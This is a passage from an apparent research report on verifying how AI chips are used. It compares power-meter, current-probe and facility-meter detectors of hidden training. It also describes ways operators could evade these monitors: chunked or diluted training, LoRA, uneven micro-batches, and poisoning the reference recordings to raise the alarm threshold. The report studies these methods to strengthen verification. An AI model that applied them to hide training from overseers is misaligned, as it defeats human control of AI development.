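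The same isolation that keeps a hospital's records private from a cloud company would also hide a training run from it. In full confidential mode, NVIDIA disables the profiling counters, because they could reveal what a program is doing, and limits the management controller to basic information about the card's health. Nertney and Mandakolathur don't say whether the host can still read ordinary power and utilization. If it can't, a cloud company would lose those readings for the customers with the most to hide, unless its contracts required a monitor inside the virtual machine.

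Nertney and Mandakolathur also list attacks the system should withstand, including software attacks, replayed data, and basic physical attacks such as placing a device on a data connection to read the traffic. They exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". This exclusion is a serious gap for a treaty, though it may be reasonable for a bank choosing a cloud company. A state that owns the building can spend months alone with the chips and bring in its best engineers. Monfared and colleagues note that researchers have already broken protections of this kind at low cost.

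Denial of service is also out of scope. An owner can always stop a GPU's reports by unplugging it or cutting its network connection, and cryptography can't prevent this. A monitoring agreement would therefore need a rule about missing reports, such as giving the verifier the right to inspect after a gap of more than a few minutes. The rule would have to allow for accidental failures, which are common in large clusters.

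### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a free service for owners and tenants of its data-center GPUs, is the closest thing to a working monitoring network. It became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest (2026). A program on the host computer sends readings on the GPUs and their connections, including power, temperature and utilization, to a cloud service. On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs, the program also collects signed evidence of the chip's configuration, which NVIDIA compares with the expected values daily or on demand. Hopper GPUs such as the H100 get the monitoring but not this configuration check, which is called attestation.

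NVIDIA describes signatures only for the configuration evidence. The other readings pass through a program on the owner's machine. When NVIDIA first announced the service in 2025, it called this data "customer managed and customizable". This arrangement is fine for a company looking for broken GPUs in its own data center, since it has no reason to falsify its own readings. An outside verifier would learn that a GPU was authentic and running approved firmware at the time of the check, but would have much weaker evidence of what the GPU had been computing.

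On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service, which already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The requirement is meant to combat smuggling by letting customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US agency that enforces export controls. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA didn't say when the requirement would start or which chips it covers. The article also cites a Georgetown University estimate that this kind of location check is accurate to about 20 miles at best.

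In Parshall's terms, the requirement does more for completeness than for correctness, since it helps establish where the chips are but not what they do. It could still matter for workload monitoring if future chips signed their power and utilization readings, because NVIDIA would already have software to collect them and a large group of customers required to run it.

### Timing puzzles for untrusted machines

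Monfared and colleagues ask what a verifier could learn if it trusted neither the host computer nor the GPU. In their method, the verifier sends the GPU a computing task, checks the answer and times the response on the verifier's own clock, instead of relying on the counters. A GPU that is busy with something else will answer late.

Monfared and colleagues built four such tests. In the hash search, the GPU tries random inputs until one gives a result below a target value, as in cryptocurrency mining. Chained squaring is a long calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors can't speed up a chain. Matrix multiplication occupies the tensor cores, the parts of the chip that do most AI arithmetic. The team ran each of these three tests alone and then alongside language models of different sizes.

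| Test | GPU | Average time alone | Average time alongside a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash search | T4 | 19.0 s | 33.3–51.6 s |
| Chained squaring | T4 | 5.1 s | 6.0–9.3 s |
| Matrix multiplication | H100 | 2.3 s | 3.0–4.7 s |

In the fourth test, the verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and later, at an unpredictable moment, requests a hash that depends on it. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer to make room for other work, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower link. That added more than 350 milliseconds, which was easy to detect over a network connection whose delay varied by about one millisecond. The test detected a 48-gigabyte language model because the model and the data together exceeded the GPU's 96 gigabytes.

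Monfared and colleagues set no alarm thresholds and report no false-alarm or detection rates, so the averages in the table don't show how accurate the tests are. Hash search times vary widely by chance, and a busy GPU will sometimes finish before an idle one. The times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its average. To tell an idle GPU from one running the smallest model, with a 5% chance of error in each direction, a verifier would have to average about 36 searches, which takes 11 to 20 minutes. Chained squaring times vary much less. In one set of 100 trials on an idle GPU, they varied by about 0.02 seconds around an average of 5.2 seconds.

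The length of the delay does not reliably indicate the size of the hidden job. In the squaring test, a model occupying 12 gigabytes slowed the GPU by 18%, while one occupying 2 gigabytes slowed it by 34%, probably because the two put their load on different parts of the chip. The tests can show that a GPU is busy, but all the competing jobs were inference, so there is no evidence yet that the tests can distinguish training from inference. They would be better suited to enforcing a rule that certain chips must stay idle than one that allows inference and forbids training.

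Honest operators would bear much of the burden. In ten-minute trials, the first three tests ran continuously, drew extra power, took up memory and noticeably slowed legitimate inference. The memory test had a negligible effect on power and speed because the GPU does no work for it between requests. But it occupies 60 of the 96 gigabytes at all times, which leaves an honest owner 36 for permitted work. A dishonest owner could use the same 36 gigabytes for training, spreading a large model over many GPUs to make it fit.

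The method also assumes that the verifier knows how fast a GPU of that model should be and that the answer comes from the right kind of chip. Monfared and colleagues designed the puzzles to run poorly on ordinary processors, and they propose a numerical fingerprint that distinguishes one GPU model from another. They acknowledge that a second GPU of the same model could answer in place of the first. This would gain an owner little, at least in the memory test, because a spare GPU has room for only one 60-gigabyte block. The owner would need a spare for every GPU under test, and could just as well have trained on the spares.

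### New chips or a separate meter

The more ambitious remedy is to build the missing protections into the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes a chip with an internal meter that counts clock cycles or some other sign of computation. The chip would read the meter, ideally inside an enclave, and sign the total with its private key. The verifier would check the signature with the matching public key. A further proposal, "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", places a secure processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure to check compliance with rules that the parties can update.

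Both designs would make readings harder to forge, but not impossible. A forger would have to do physical work on each chip instead of writing a single piece of software. O'Gara and colleagues list attacks on the enclaves and meters among the likely responses, and they consider protection against a well-resourced state an open research problem.

They also warn of a "significant lead time" before a hardware or software change reaches commercial production, which is their reason for starting the research before governments have decided whether they want it. Some functions might need only firmware or driver updates that use the secure boot and enclaves chips already have. Any function that needs new hardware will leave existing chips uncovered until owners replace them.

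A verifier can attach its own power meter to a machine much sooner and compare the measured power with what the counters report. Rahman and Tajdari did this on a small scale, using a household smart plug to measure wall power during 49 workloads and matching the measurements to the GPU's readings to within half a second. For ordinary work, wall power was 68–80 watts higher than the GPU's reading, so a forged reading more than about 12 watts too low would always push the difference above that range. The difference would probably vary more on a data-center server with eight GPUs.

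With the meter in place, an owner who is training a model but reports the power of an inference job has to make the real consumption match that report from second to second. That usually means slowing the training or adding other work, and either one reduces the throughput that the owner forged the readings to protect. The alternative is to defeat the meter as well, but the meter doesn't run the owner's software.

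However, the comparison checks only one of the nine counters, so the values for memory or processor activity could still be false. It is also weak when the permitted work draws about as much power as training, since the owner would barely need to change the power reading. A meter also becomes less precise as it covers more machines. If the verifier can predict the power of a hall of 10,000 GPUs only to within 1%, the comparison can't rule out false readings from 100 GPUs.

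Metering every server separately would solve the last problem but would need much more equipment. Spot checks are cheaper. If a tenth of the servers send forged readings and a check on one of them has an 80% chance of exposing it, 28 random checks give a 90% chance of finding at least one, using the formula Shavit applies to chip inspections. This holds only if the owner can't tell which servers the verifier is checking, because otherwise the owner could run permitted work on those servers and report it accurately. The verifier might have to install sealed sensors on every server and keep secret which ones it reads.

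For the GPUs now in use, a separate meter is the more practical choice, and neither side has to trust the chipmaker. Signed counters would add much more detail once they exist. If both were in use, an owner who wanted to falsify the readings would have to tamper with the chips and also make the real power draw match the false readings.

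## Measuring current at the GPU's supply cable

A power meter on a server can expose a false power reading, but it can't identify what the server is computing. A faster probe on the cable that feeds a single GPU might do both. Two studies, from September and November 2026, test this approach on an NVIDIA H200 NVL, a data-center card with its own supply cable. Gargiulo and Kulp build a classifier that recognizes training, while Kimpson models only the permitted work and flags whatever differs from it.

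### What the counters miss

Both studies use a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that clips around the cable. When the current in the cable changes, the magnetic field around it changes too, which induces a voltage in the coil. A steady current induces no voltage, so the coil measures fluctuations in the GPU's current, not how many watts the GPU uses.

The GPU's own power sensor can't follow these fluctuations. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and found that the sensors on the A100 and H100 sample power during only 25% of the running time. When they ran the same short program repeatedly on an A100, the reported draw ranged from about 80 to 200 watts. NVIDIA's documentation describes the standard reading on recent chips as a one-second average. If a GPU's power halved for 50 milliseconds, that average would fall by only 2.5%.

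Events this short matter because the optimizer update can be one of them. Memory speed limits the update because the GPU fetches every trainable weight and its gradient but does only a few operations on each. While the arithmetic units wait for data, the current's fluctuations shrink and shift toward lower frequencies.

Inference also has periods of lower power draw. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power of GPUs serving language models. Prefill, in which the model reads the whole prompt at once, kept the arithmetic units busy and drew a lot of power. Decode, in which the model writes the answer one token at a time, depended mostly on memory speed and drew less. A detector therefore has to distinguish the optimizer's dip from other drops in power by its depth and frequencies.

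### Recognizing training in five seconds

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 ordinary five-second recordings. The recordings cover 25 non-AI workloads and 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each doing inference and three kinds of training. The classifier is a two-stage random forest, like the one in the counter study. It uses 30 features, such as the share of the signal in each frequency band, none of which depends on the overall strength of the current.

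The classifier correctly labeled 97% of recordings as training, inference or non-AI work when tested on models absent from its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

Cutting the sampling rate by a factor of 256, to about 38,000 readings a second, reduced accuracy only from 96.6% to 94.6%, so a much cheaper instrument might be enough for this classifier.

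The inference recordings were less realistic than the training ones because they contain only forward passes similar to prefill, while a real server spends much of its time on decode. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence about how often the classifier would wrongly flag a busy chatbot service.

### Four disguises and their penalties

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of disguised training, ten for each combination of disguise and model. Chunking disguises training by splitting the optimizer update into small pieces with inference between them, and throttling does so by slowing the training. Dilution mixes ordinary training steps with decoy inference, and diluted LoRA does the same with low-rank adaptation.

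The penalties below are for the four models the paper lists. The detection rates are averages over all 17 models, given as 95% confidence intervals.

| Disguise | Throughput penalty | Detected with no disguises in the training data | Detected with only the other three disguises in the training data | Same, with the dip rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunked update | 28.1–55.8% | 100% | 100% | not applied |
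| Throttling | 39.1–41.7% | 74–92% | 100% | not applied |
| Dilution | 48.1–56.2% | 80–100% | 99–100% | not applied |
| Diluted LoRA | 33.8–69.3% | 30–74% | 48–88% | 98–100% |

Chunking caused the smallest slowdown, 28.1%, but the classifier caught every chunked recording, even when it had not been trained on disguised ones. None of the four disguises reliably escaped the strongest version of the detector, so the slowdown needed to escape it is still unknown. It could be more than 69.3%, or less if someone found a cleverer method.

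The slowdowns also varied widely between models. Diluted LoRA slowed the smallest model in the table, Qwen3 4B, by 69.3% but the largest, GPT-OSS 20B, by only 33.8%. Chunking and ordinary dilution also slowed GPT-OSS the least. If larger models generally lost less speed, the slowdowns would be a poor deterrent for the training runs that matter most to regulators. But four models are too few to establish such a trend, and GPT-OSS also differs from the other three in using only part of its weights for each token.

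### Why low-rank adaptation is hard to detect

LoRA changes few weights, so its optimizer update is very short. In the diluted recordings, the update takes up about 50 milliseconds of the five seconds, or 1%. The classifier's features describe the recording as a whole, so such a brief event hardly changes them.

Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the quietest moment in each recording. It measures the strength of the fluctuations, e, every half a millisecond and calculates

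dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of e) / (median of e)

Steady forward and backward passes give a depth near 0, while diluted LoRA recordings have a median of about 0.68. The rule relabels a recording from inference to training if the depth exceeds a threshold (0.32 to 0.47, depending on the classifier version) and more than half of the signal at that moment lies below 10 kHz. The frequency condition is meant to exclude pauses, since an idle GPU produces mostly high-frequency noise and a 500 kHz tone.

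Even when the classifier was trained without disguises, the rule raised detection of diluted LoRA from 30–74% to 90–100%. Its effect on false alarms is less certain. Gargiulo and Kulp chose the threshold so that the rule would relabel none of the ordinary inference and non-AI recordings, which guaranteed that it would add no false alarms on those recordings. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule added 0.6 percentage points to the false-alarm rate of the classifier trained without disguises, and 2.5 points to that of the classifier trained on the other three. If training made up 1% of a site's recordings, an extra 2.5 points would produce more false alarms than there were training recordings.

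Real inference could make this worse, because a server switches between prefill and the quieter decode phase, and the threshold was never tested against decode. The rule may also need faster sampling than the classifier does, since an instrument taking 38,000 readings a second couldn't detect a tone at 500 kHz.

In return for being harder to detect, LoRA limits the operator to adapting an existing model.

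Gargiulo and Kulp compare their 48–88% with the 42.6% that Rahman and Tajdari measured using counters, and suggest that the probe makes this kind of evasion substantially harder. But the 42.6% comes from a white-box disguise, and the probe study had no white-box test. Ordinary dilution allows a fairer comparison. Without examples of that disguise, the probe caught 99–100% and the counters 87.3%, although the studies used different mixtures of training and decoy work. The probe is probably somewhat better at detection.

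### Modeling only permitted work

A classifier built to detect training may miss a training run that is disguised in an unfamiliar way. Scher and Thiergart proposed verifying permitted work instead. Inspectors would get temporary access to the operator's code, confirm that the chips were doing permitted work, and record the power signature of that work. Afterward they would only need to check that the power signal still matched, and could review the code again if the signal changed.

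Kimpson tested this idea on 23.4 hours of current recordings, taken at about 200,000 readings a second. The permitted activity was prefill and decode on one small language model, with 168 million parameters, as well as leaving the GPU idle. Kimpson trained an isolation forest on five-second windows of this activity. This kind of model splits its examples at random until each one is alone. A few splits are enough to separate an unusual window from the rest, so it gets a high anomaly score. Kimpson then set the alarm threshold at the score exceeded by 5% of the windows in separate recordings of permitted activity.

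The study included five ways to disguise training. Time-sharing alternates training with inference, while co-location runs both at once as separate processes. Jitter and padding change the timing of the training steps, and a power cap lowers the GPU's power limit. The isolation forest had no examples of training, disguised or not, yet flagged at least 99.9% of training windows in every group. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones.

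Kimpson also ran the detector continuously over a day of recordings in which short episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, were hidden in inference by time-sharing. The detector caught all 188 complete episodes, and in 47 cases an alarm was already active when the episode began. For new alarms, the median delay from the first training step was 3.0 seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the GPU was idle for all except 28 minutes of that time. It raised none during those 28 minutes of decode, but that period was too short to rule out a rate of six an hour. The day included no declared prefill.

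Some of the hidden training also came close to passing as permitted work. The alarm threshold was a score of 0.629, and the lowest window score in the hardest co-location run was 0.658. Resampling the calibration recordings gave thresholds from 0.545 to 0.641. An operator who tuned the disguise to the detector might get below the threshold. Kimpson tested neither such an operator nor diluted LoRA.

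Kimpson also did not measure how much the disguises slowed training. The co-location runs were meant to give training 25%, 50% or 75% of the GPU, which suggests that it lost very roughly 75%, 50% or 25% of the speed it would have had alone. As with paid decoy work, the real loss would be smaller for an operator who had to serve the inference anyway.

### Corrupted reference recordings

The operator runs the GPU while the verifier records the permitted work, so the operator could make the reference wrong by secretly training at the same time. Kimpson tested the effect of a wrong reference by changing either the examples that the forest learns from or the calibration recordings that set the threshold.

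| Reference | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes caught | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Only decode, in both parts | All co-location windows flagged | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Only decode in the examples, decode and idle in the calibration | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |
| Training added as 5% of the calibration | Hardest co-location run missed completely | Fewer windows flagged |
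| Training added as 7% of the examples | Full fine-tuning missed completely | Fewer windows flagged |

If inspectors forget to record an idle GPU, the monitor raises an alarm almost whenever the GPU is idle, so they soon discover the mistake. The other failures give no such warning, because the monitor raises no alarm during permitted work, as it should, but also raises none during hidden training.

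The threshold is set so that only 5% of the windows in the calibration recordings can score above it, which means someone could raise it by adding training to those recordings. Once training makes up 5% of the windows, the threshold rises to the level of training's scores, and other training can score below it. In Kimpson's data, this took 18 windows of training added to 340 of permitted work, or about 90 seconds in half an hour. Someone could also raise the threshold by mistake. When the forest had learned only from decode, idle windows scored high, so including them in the calibration raised the threshold enough to hide every episode.

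Including model training in the examples the forest learns from weakens the monitor in a different way, by making training look normal. Adding 50 windows of model training to the existing 680, or about four minutes in an hour, was enough to hide full fine-tuning, but the monitor still flagged all of the LoRA training.

A verifier can check for silent failure by running known training and seeing whether the monitor flags it. This test exposed the mistake with the idle recordings, because the blinded monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. It did not expose the 90 seconds of training in the calibration, because that monitor still flagged more than 99.6% of training that ran alone, though it missed training that ran alongside inference. The verifier therefore has to test with training disguised well enough to resemble the permitted work, even though the method needs no such examples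 to operate.

The more direct protection is for inspectors to control what runs during the recording. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may struggle to confirm they are seeing the true code. Kimpson compares the problem to nuclear disarmament, where inspectors can check a warhead against a template but must first establish that the template is authentic.

One inspection is also unlikely to be enough. Kimpson built a small reference from about four minutes of one decode recording, and comparing against it wrongly flagged 11% of the rest of that recording and 29% of decode from other days. The verifier should therefore record over several sessions, and do so again after major changes to the operator's models or software. Each repeat takes time and gives the operator another chance to corrupt the reference.

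### Choosing between the two methods

The classifier needs labeled examples of training and other work, preferably including disguised training, which the verifier can collect on its own hardware. The one-class method needs recordings of permitted work only, but they must come from the operator's GPU unless signatures turn out to transfer well between chips.

Both can fail on permitted work missing from their examples. Kimpson rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published recordings and applied them to the new data. The version trained without disguises completely missed the hardest co-location run. The version trained with disguises caught it but also labeled all permitted prefill as training. The rebuilt classifier was only 91% accurate on the original recordings, so the original may have done somewhat better on the new data.

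Much of the one-class method's success seems to come from training on the GPU it monitors. Kimpson also trained an ordinary classifier on data from that GPU, including its permitted work, and it too caught all 188 episodes. The classifier's weakest result against an unfamiliar disguise was 76%, on one of the jitter runs.

More important in practice, the classifier's alarm is evidence of training, whereas the one-class alarm shows only that the GPU is doing something undeclared. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI work, the one-class monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time and the classifier never was. A treaty could require operators to declare every workload and explain any departure from what they declared. A cloud company can hardly ask thousands of customers to do that, so a classifier suits it better. The one-class method is more promising for a site that runs a few stable models and accepts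 regular inspections.

### Probes at a large site

The sensors are cheap. In *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a funding proposal for further experiments, Rahman budgets $150 for a Rogowski coil and $200 for a converter that digitizes several channels. Even with a separate converter for every coil, equipping 10,000 GPUs would cost about $3.5 million at those prices, which is little compared with the cost of the GPUs. Sealed instruments that two rival states could both trust would cost more, and installing and guarding them would add to the total.

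The volume of data would also be manageable if each probe did some of the analysis itself. At Kimpson's sampling rate and two bytes per reading, 10,000 probes would produce about 350 terabytes a day. Reducing each five-second window to 25 features, as Kimpson did, would leave a tiny fraction of that.

Recording the references would take more effort. Kimpson used about 1.4 hours of permitted work for one GPU running one small model. Doing the same on 10,000 GPUs would take 14,000 GPU-hours, and inspectors would have to make sure nobody trained anything during the recording. The GPUs could run in parallel, and one reference might serve many identical cards, but neither study tested a second H200. A company serving dozens of models would have much more to record.

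False alarms would also be a problem, since an error that is rare on one GPU would occur regularly across 10,000. The verifier could look for many alarms at once, because a large training run should trigger them on thousands of GPUs. But a software update might also trigger many alarms at once, and it would look like a large hidden run until someone investigated.

The biggest obstacle may be that most large training clusters use GPU modules that draw power through a shared circuit board, rather than through their own cables as the H200 NVL does. Measuring each module separately would probably require changes to the server. A probe on the supply to the whole board would be easier to install, but it would measure the combined current of up to eight GPUs. If they are all training the same model, their optimizer updates should coincide, which might make the dip easier to find. Inference on the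 other GPUs could hide the dip if only one were training.

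## Looking for the rhythm of training in a facility's power

A single meter on a building's electricity supply removes the need to reach every GPU. It is too slow to register the brief dip in power during one optimizer update, but it can register the iteration cadence, the roughly once-a-second cycle of a synchronized training run. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues published a method for finding this cycle, a minimum specification for the meter, and estimates of what an operator would lose by evading detection. They tested the method on simulated power readings because companies keep their facility-scale measurements private.

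### How thousands of GPUs produce one signal

The rhythm arises because GPUs wait for the gradient exchange in each training step. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA explain in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025) that power during this wait can fall close to that of an idle chip. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing these swings, gives the example of a job on 50,000 GPUs that draws 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating.

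The swing is so large because the GPUs all pause at the same moment. If 10,000 GPUs each drop by 200 watts at once, the facility's load falls by 2 megawatts. If they rise and fall by 200 watts independently, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically varies by only about 20 kilowatts. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* that synchronized variation grows in proportion to the number of loads, while independent variation grows only with the square root of that number.

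Inference servers' power draws are much closer to independent. *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (2026), a study of these draws, attributes their pattern to a mix of short and long prompts rather than phases shared by the whole fleet. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) likewise finds that inference doesn't create the repeated facility-wide swings that training does.

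A regular swing in power is easiest to find in a spectrum, which shows how much of a signal's variation occurs at each frequency. A cycle that repeats once a second produces a narrow peak, called a line, at 1 hertz (Hz). Choukse and colleagues recorded the power of a large production job and found its variation concentrated between 0.2 and 3 Hz.

The line moves because the length of a step keeps changing. Every GPU waits for the slowest one, so if an overheating card stretches each step from 1.0 to 1.2 seconds, the line moves from 1.0 to 0.83 Hz, then moves back when the card recovers. Such slowdowns are common. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, studied five months of jobs at ByteDance and found that 42.5% of them ran at least 10% slower because of slow workers. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operations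 report from a 504-GPU cluster, describes operators repeatedly removing machines that still worked but had slowed down.

### Following a line that moves

The simplest way to look for a line is to compute one spectrum for the whole recording and check for a sharp peak. This works only if the cadence is steady, because when it varies, the peak spreads across many frequencies and is lost in the background noise.

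Kimpson and colleagues instead borrow a tracker developed for passive sonar and later used to search for gravitational waves. They cut a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping 16-second frames and compute a spectrum for each. Between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, where they expect to find the cadence, each spectrum has 23 frequency bins, 0.0625 Hz apart. The tracker then looks for a path through the frames that stays on bins with high spectral power and shifts little in frequency from one frame to the next.

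Brightness is relative. If S(k, j) is the power in bin k of frame j, and M(j) is the median power across the 23 bins of that frame, the contrast is

L(k, j) = ln S(k, j) − ln M(j)

A bin with median power has a contrast of 0, and a bin with ten times that power has a contrast of about 2.3. Dividing by the frame's median prevents a general rise in the facility's power from looking like a line.

A path chooses one bin, k(j), in each of N frames. The score of the recording is

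V = (1/N) × the maximum over all paths of [ Σ L(k(j), j) − λ Σ |k(j) − k(j−1)| ]

The first sum adds up the contrast along the path. The second penalizes movement, and with λ set to 1, each shift to a neighboring bin subtracts one unit of contrast from the score. The best path will follow a real line as it drifts, because staying on the line adds more contrast than the shift subtracts. In a recording of inference, the bright spots appear at scattered frequencies, and a path that moved between them would lose most of its score to the penalty. There are 23^36 possible paths, but the Viterbi algorithm finds the best one exactly without trying them all, by working forward through the frames and keeping only the best path to each bin.

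The verifier raises an alarm when V exceeds a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.91 so that 1% of simulated recordings without a large training run would exceed it. One typical inference recording scored 0.73.

In the main test, one training run accounted for 90% of the facility's peak AI load, and small training and fine-tuning jobs made up the rest. In the recordings without a large run, inference took its place. The table shows the share of undisguised runs that each method detected as the cadence drifted further.

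| Typical wander of the cadence | Detected by the tracker | Detected by a test for a fixed peak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1 Hz | 100% | 59% |
| 0.4 Hz | 100% | 23% |
| 1.5 Hz | 96% | – |

The tracker has little room for improvement when runs are honest. Kimpson and colleagues also calculated a near-optimal test that used the exact average spectrum of each kind of simulated work, which no real verifier would know, and its detection rate was 100% throughout.

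### The least a meter must do

Detection stays above about 90% if the meter takes at least two readings a second, averages each reading over no more than half a second, and sits on a supply that doesn't filter out the training rhythm.

The first condition exists because a meter can correctly represent only frequencies up to half its reading rate. At one reading a second, that limit is 0.5 Hz, below nearly all the simulated cadences, and detection falls to 33%. At two readings a second, the limit is 1 Hz. A faster cadence then appears at a false, lower frequency (1.3 Hz appears as 0.7 Hz), but the tracker can follow that frequency just as well. Many meters filter out frequencies above the limit to prevent this error, and a verifier with such a meter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

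Averaging matters because a reading that covers a whole cycle contains equal parts of the high and low phases. For a cadence of frequency f and an averaging time τ, the fraction of the swing that survives is

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

Averaging over half a second leaves 64% of a 1 Hz power swing, and averaging over a full second removes it. In the simulations, lengthening the averaging window from half a second to one second cut detection from 94% to 32%, even with 20 readings a second. For the same reason, summing one-second averages from every GPU's own power counter would be a poor substitute for a meter.

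Electrical equipment between the chips and the meter can also suppress a narrow range of frequencies. Halving the power swing near the frequency of the training rhythm had almost no effect on detection, but removing 90–100% of the swing around 1.0–1.2 Hz cut detection to 45–63%.

Grid companies already own instruments fast enough to detect the rhythm of training, called phasor measurement units, which report voltage and current dozens of times a second. According to NASPI, a North American group that promotes precise grid measurement, grid companies widely use them to detect oscillations of about 0.1–2 Hz. PNNL (2026), a US national laboratory, cautions that the units' internal filtering can make an oscillation look much smaller than it is, so a verifier would have to test each model of unit.

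The grid's ordinary telemetry takes one reading a second, which is too slow for the tracker, but Chaudhary and colleagues use it to detect whether the loads at several substations rise and fall together in episodes of 10–30 seconds. Their method could in principle reveal a synchronized training run spread over several sites, but they designed it to help grid operators plan reserves and tested it on a simulated grid with three data centers.

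### Eight ways to disturb the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues gave the simulated operator full knowledge of the detector, its threshold and the meter. They tried eight disguises, one at a time, at 46 settings in all. At 43 of those settings, the tracker caught at least 95% of five-minute windows.

| What the operator changes | Most windows hidden from the tracker | Extra time per token c |
|---|---|---|
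| Random idle time between steps | 24% | 159% |
| A cadence that drifts more widely | 3% or less | 356% at one setting |
| Amount of real work in each step | 55% | about 0% |
| Random slips in when each step starts | 0% | no measurement |
| Cadence near the edge of the search band | 0% | no measurement |
| Gradual transitions between high and low power | 0% | no measurement |
| Extra computing to fill the low-power phase | 0% | no separate measurement |
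| Large run's share of the facility's power | 0% | no measurement |

The first four disguises disturb the timing of steps. Adding idle time can lengthen a step but never shorten it, so to make step times vary both above and below the average, the operator has to make the average much longer than the hardware requires. Slowing training further didn't hide it better, either. At a setting that added 375% to the time per token, random idle time hid only 12% of windows. Against the test for a fixed peak, it hid up to 88%.

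Changing how often the power cycle repeats doesn't hide training if the new rate is still within the band the tracker searches. Smoothing the transitions between high and low power removes the cycle's sharp edges but leaves its basic rhythm.

Two of the perfect detection rates may not show that the tracker can find the large run. At the fullest setting of the seventh disguise, the low-power phase draws as much as the high-power phase, so the large run should have no rhythm to detect. The tracker still flagged every window. It may have been detecting the small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background, whose faint lines would be easier to find without noisy inference on the same meter.

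The test of the last disguise has a similar problem. When the simulation reduced the large run's share of the power to as little as 20%, the rest went to other training and fine-tuning jobs, which have lines of their own. The result is therefore weak evidence about a run hidden among inference, the mixture an AI company would be most likely to have.

Only one disguise hid training in most windows. In the simulation, every step of an undisguised run combined eight micro-batches. The disguised run drew a new number of micro-batches at random for each step, so a very short step might come just before one lasting several seconds, and the power draw lost its regular pulse. The GPUs were never idle and processed tokens at the normal rate.

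Kimpson and colleagues tried two versions. In the first, about one step in ten combined 64 micro-batches or more, which raised the average from 8 to 25 per step. This version hid 55% of windows. The second kept the average at 8 and hid 73% of windows.

### Why uneven batches slow learning

This disguise makes training less efficient. Training estimates the gradient from a batch of text, and a larger batch gives a less noisy estimate, which permits a bigger step. But once the estimate is good, adding more text barely improves it.

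The gradient noise scale measures where this happens. McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, introduced a simple model in which a step on a batch of size B makes this fraction of the progress of a step with no noise:

h(B) = B / (B + B_noise)

When the batch size B equals the noise scale B_noise, a training step makes half the possible progress. Much smaller batches make progress almost in proportion to their size, and much larger ones waste most of their extra data.

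Kimpson and colleagues measured a noise scale of about 14 micro-batches in their experiment. With that value, an honest step of 8 micro-batches makes 36% of the possible progress. A step of 64 makes 82%, so it uses eight times the data for little more than twice the progress.

Uneven steps waste data even when the average step size is unchanged. Suppose the operator alternates between steps of 1 and 15 micro-batches. Those two steps make 0.58 units of progress, while two even steps of 8 make 0.73 from the same amount of data, so the disguised run would need about 25% more tokens to make the same progress.

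The measured learning cost was much larger than the formula predicts. Kimpson and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens, using the same text in the same order and changing only how many micro-batches each step combined. The version that hid 55% of windows had a learning cost of 267%, compared with 163% from the formula. The version that hid 73% had a learning cost of 93%, and tuning the settings separately for honest and disguised training lowered this to 81%. With the measured noise scale, the formula gives only about 25% for that version. The formula explains why the disguise has a learning cost but predicts its size poorly.

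These costs may be quite different in a large model. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the critical batch size, the largest batch that doesn't harm learning, for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The gradient noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. In both models, the measured critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and leveled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens.

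If an operator's usual batches are far below that limit, even a batch several times larger would waste little, and the learning cost would be well under 93%. An operator whose batches are already near the limit, perhaps because spreading the work over many GPUs requires large batches, would lose much more. It could shrink all its batches to make room for variation, but the GPUs would then exchange gradients more often for the same number of tokens and spend more of their time waiting.

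If the slowdowns measured on the small model held, a 180-day run would take 326 days with the tuned second version, 661 with the first, and 466 with random idle time, which hides far less. All three are shorter than Parshall's 740-day limit for a worthwhile run. The operator would worry more about a meter that keeps recording throughout the extra months.

### From five-minute windows to whole runs

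A disguise that hides 73% of windows still leaves 27% for the verifier to find. To combine the evidence from many windows, Kimpson and colleagues compare each one with 5,000 simulated windows from facilities without a large training run. If m of those score at least as high, then

p = (1 + m) / 5,001

and the window contributes a factor of

e = 1 / (2√p)

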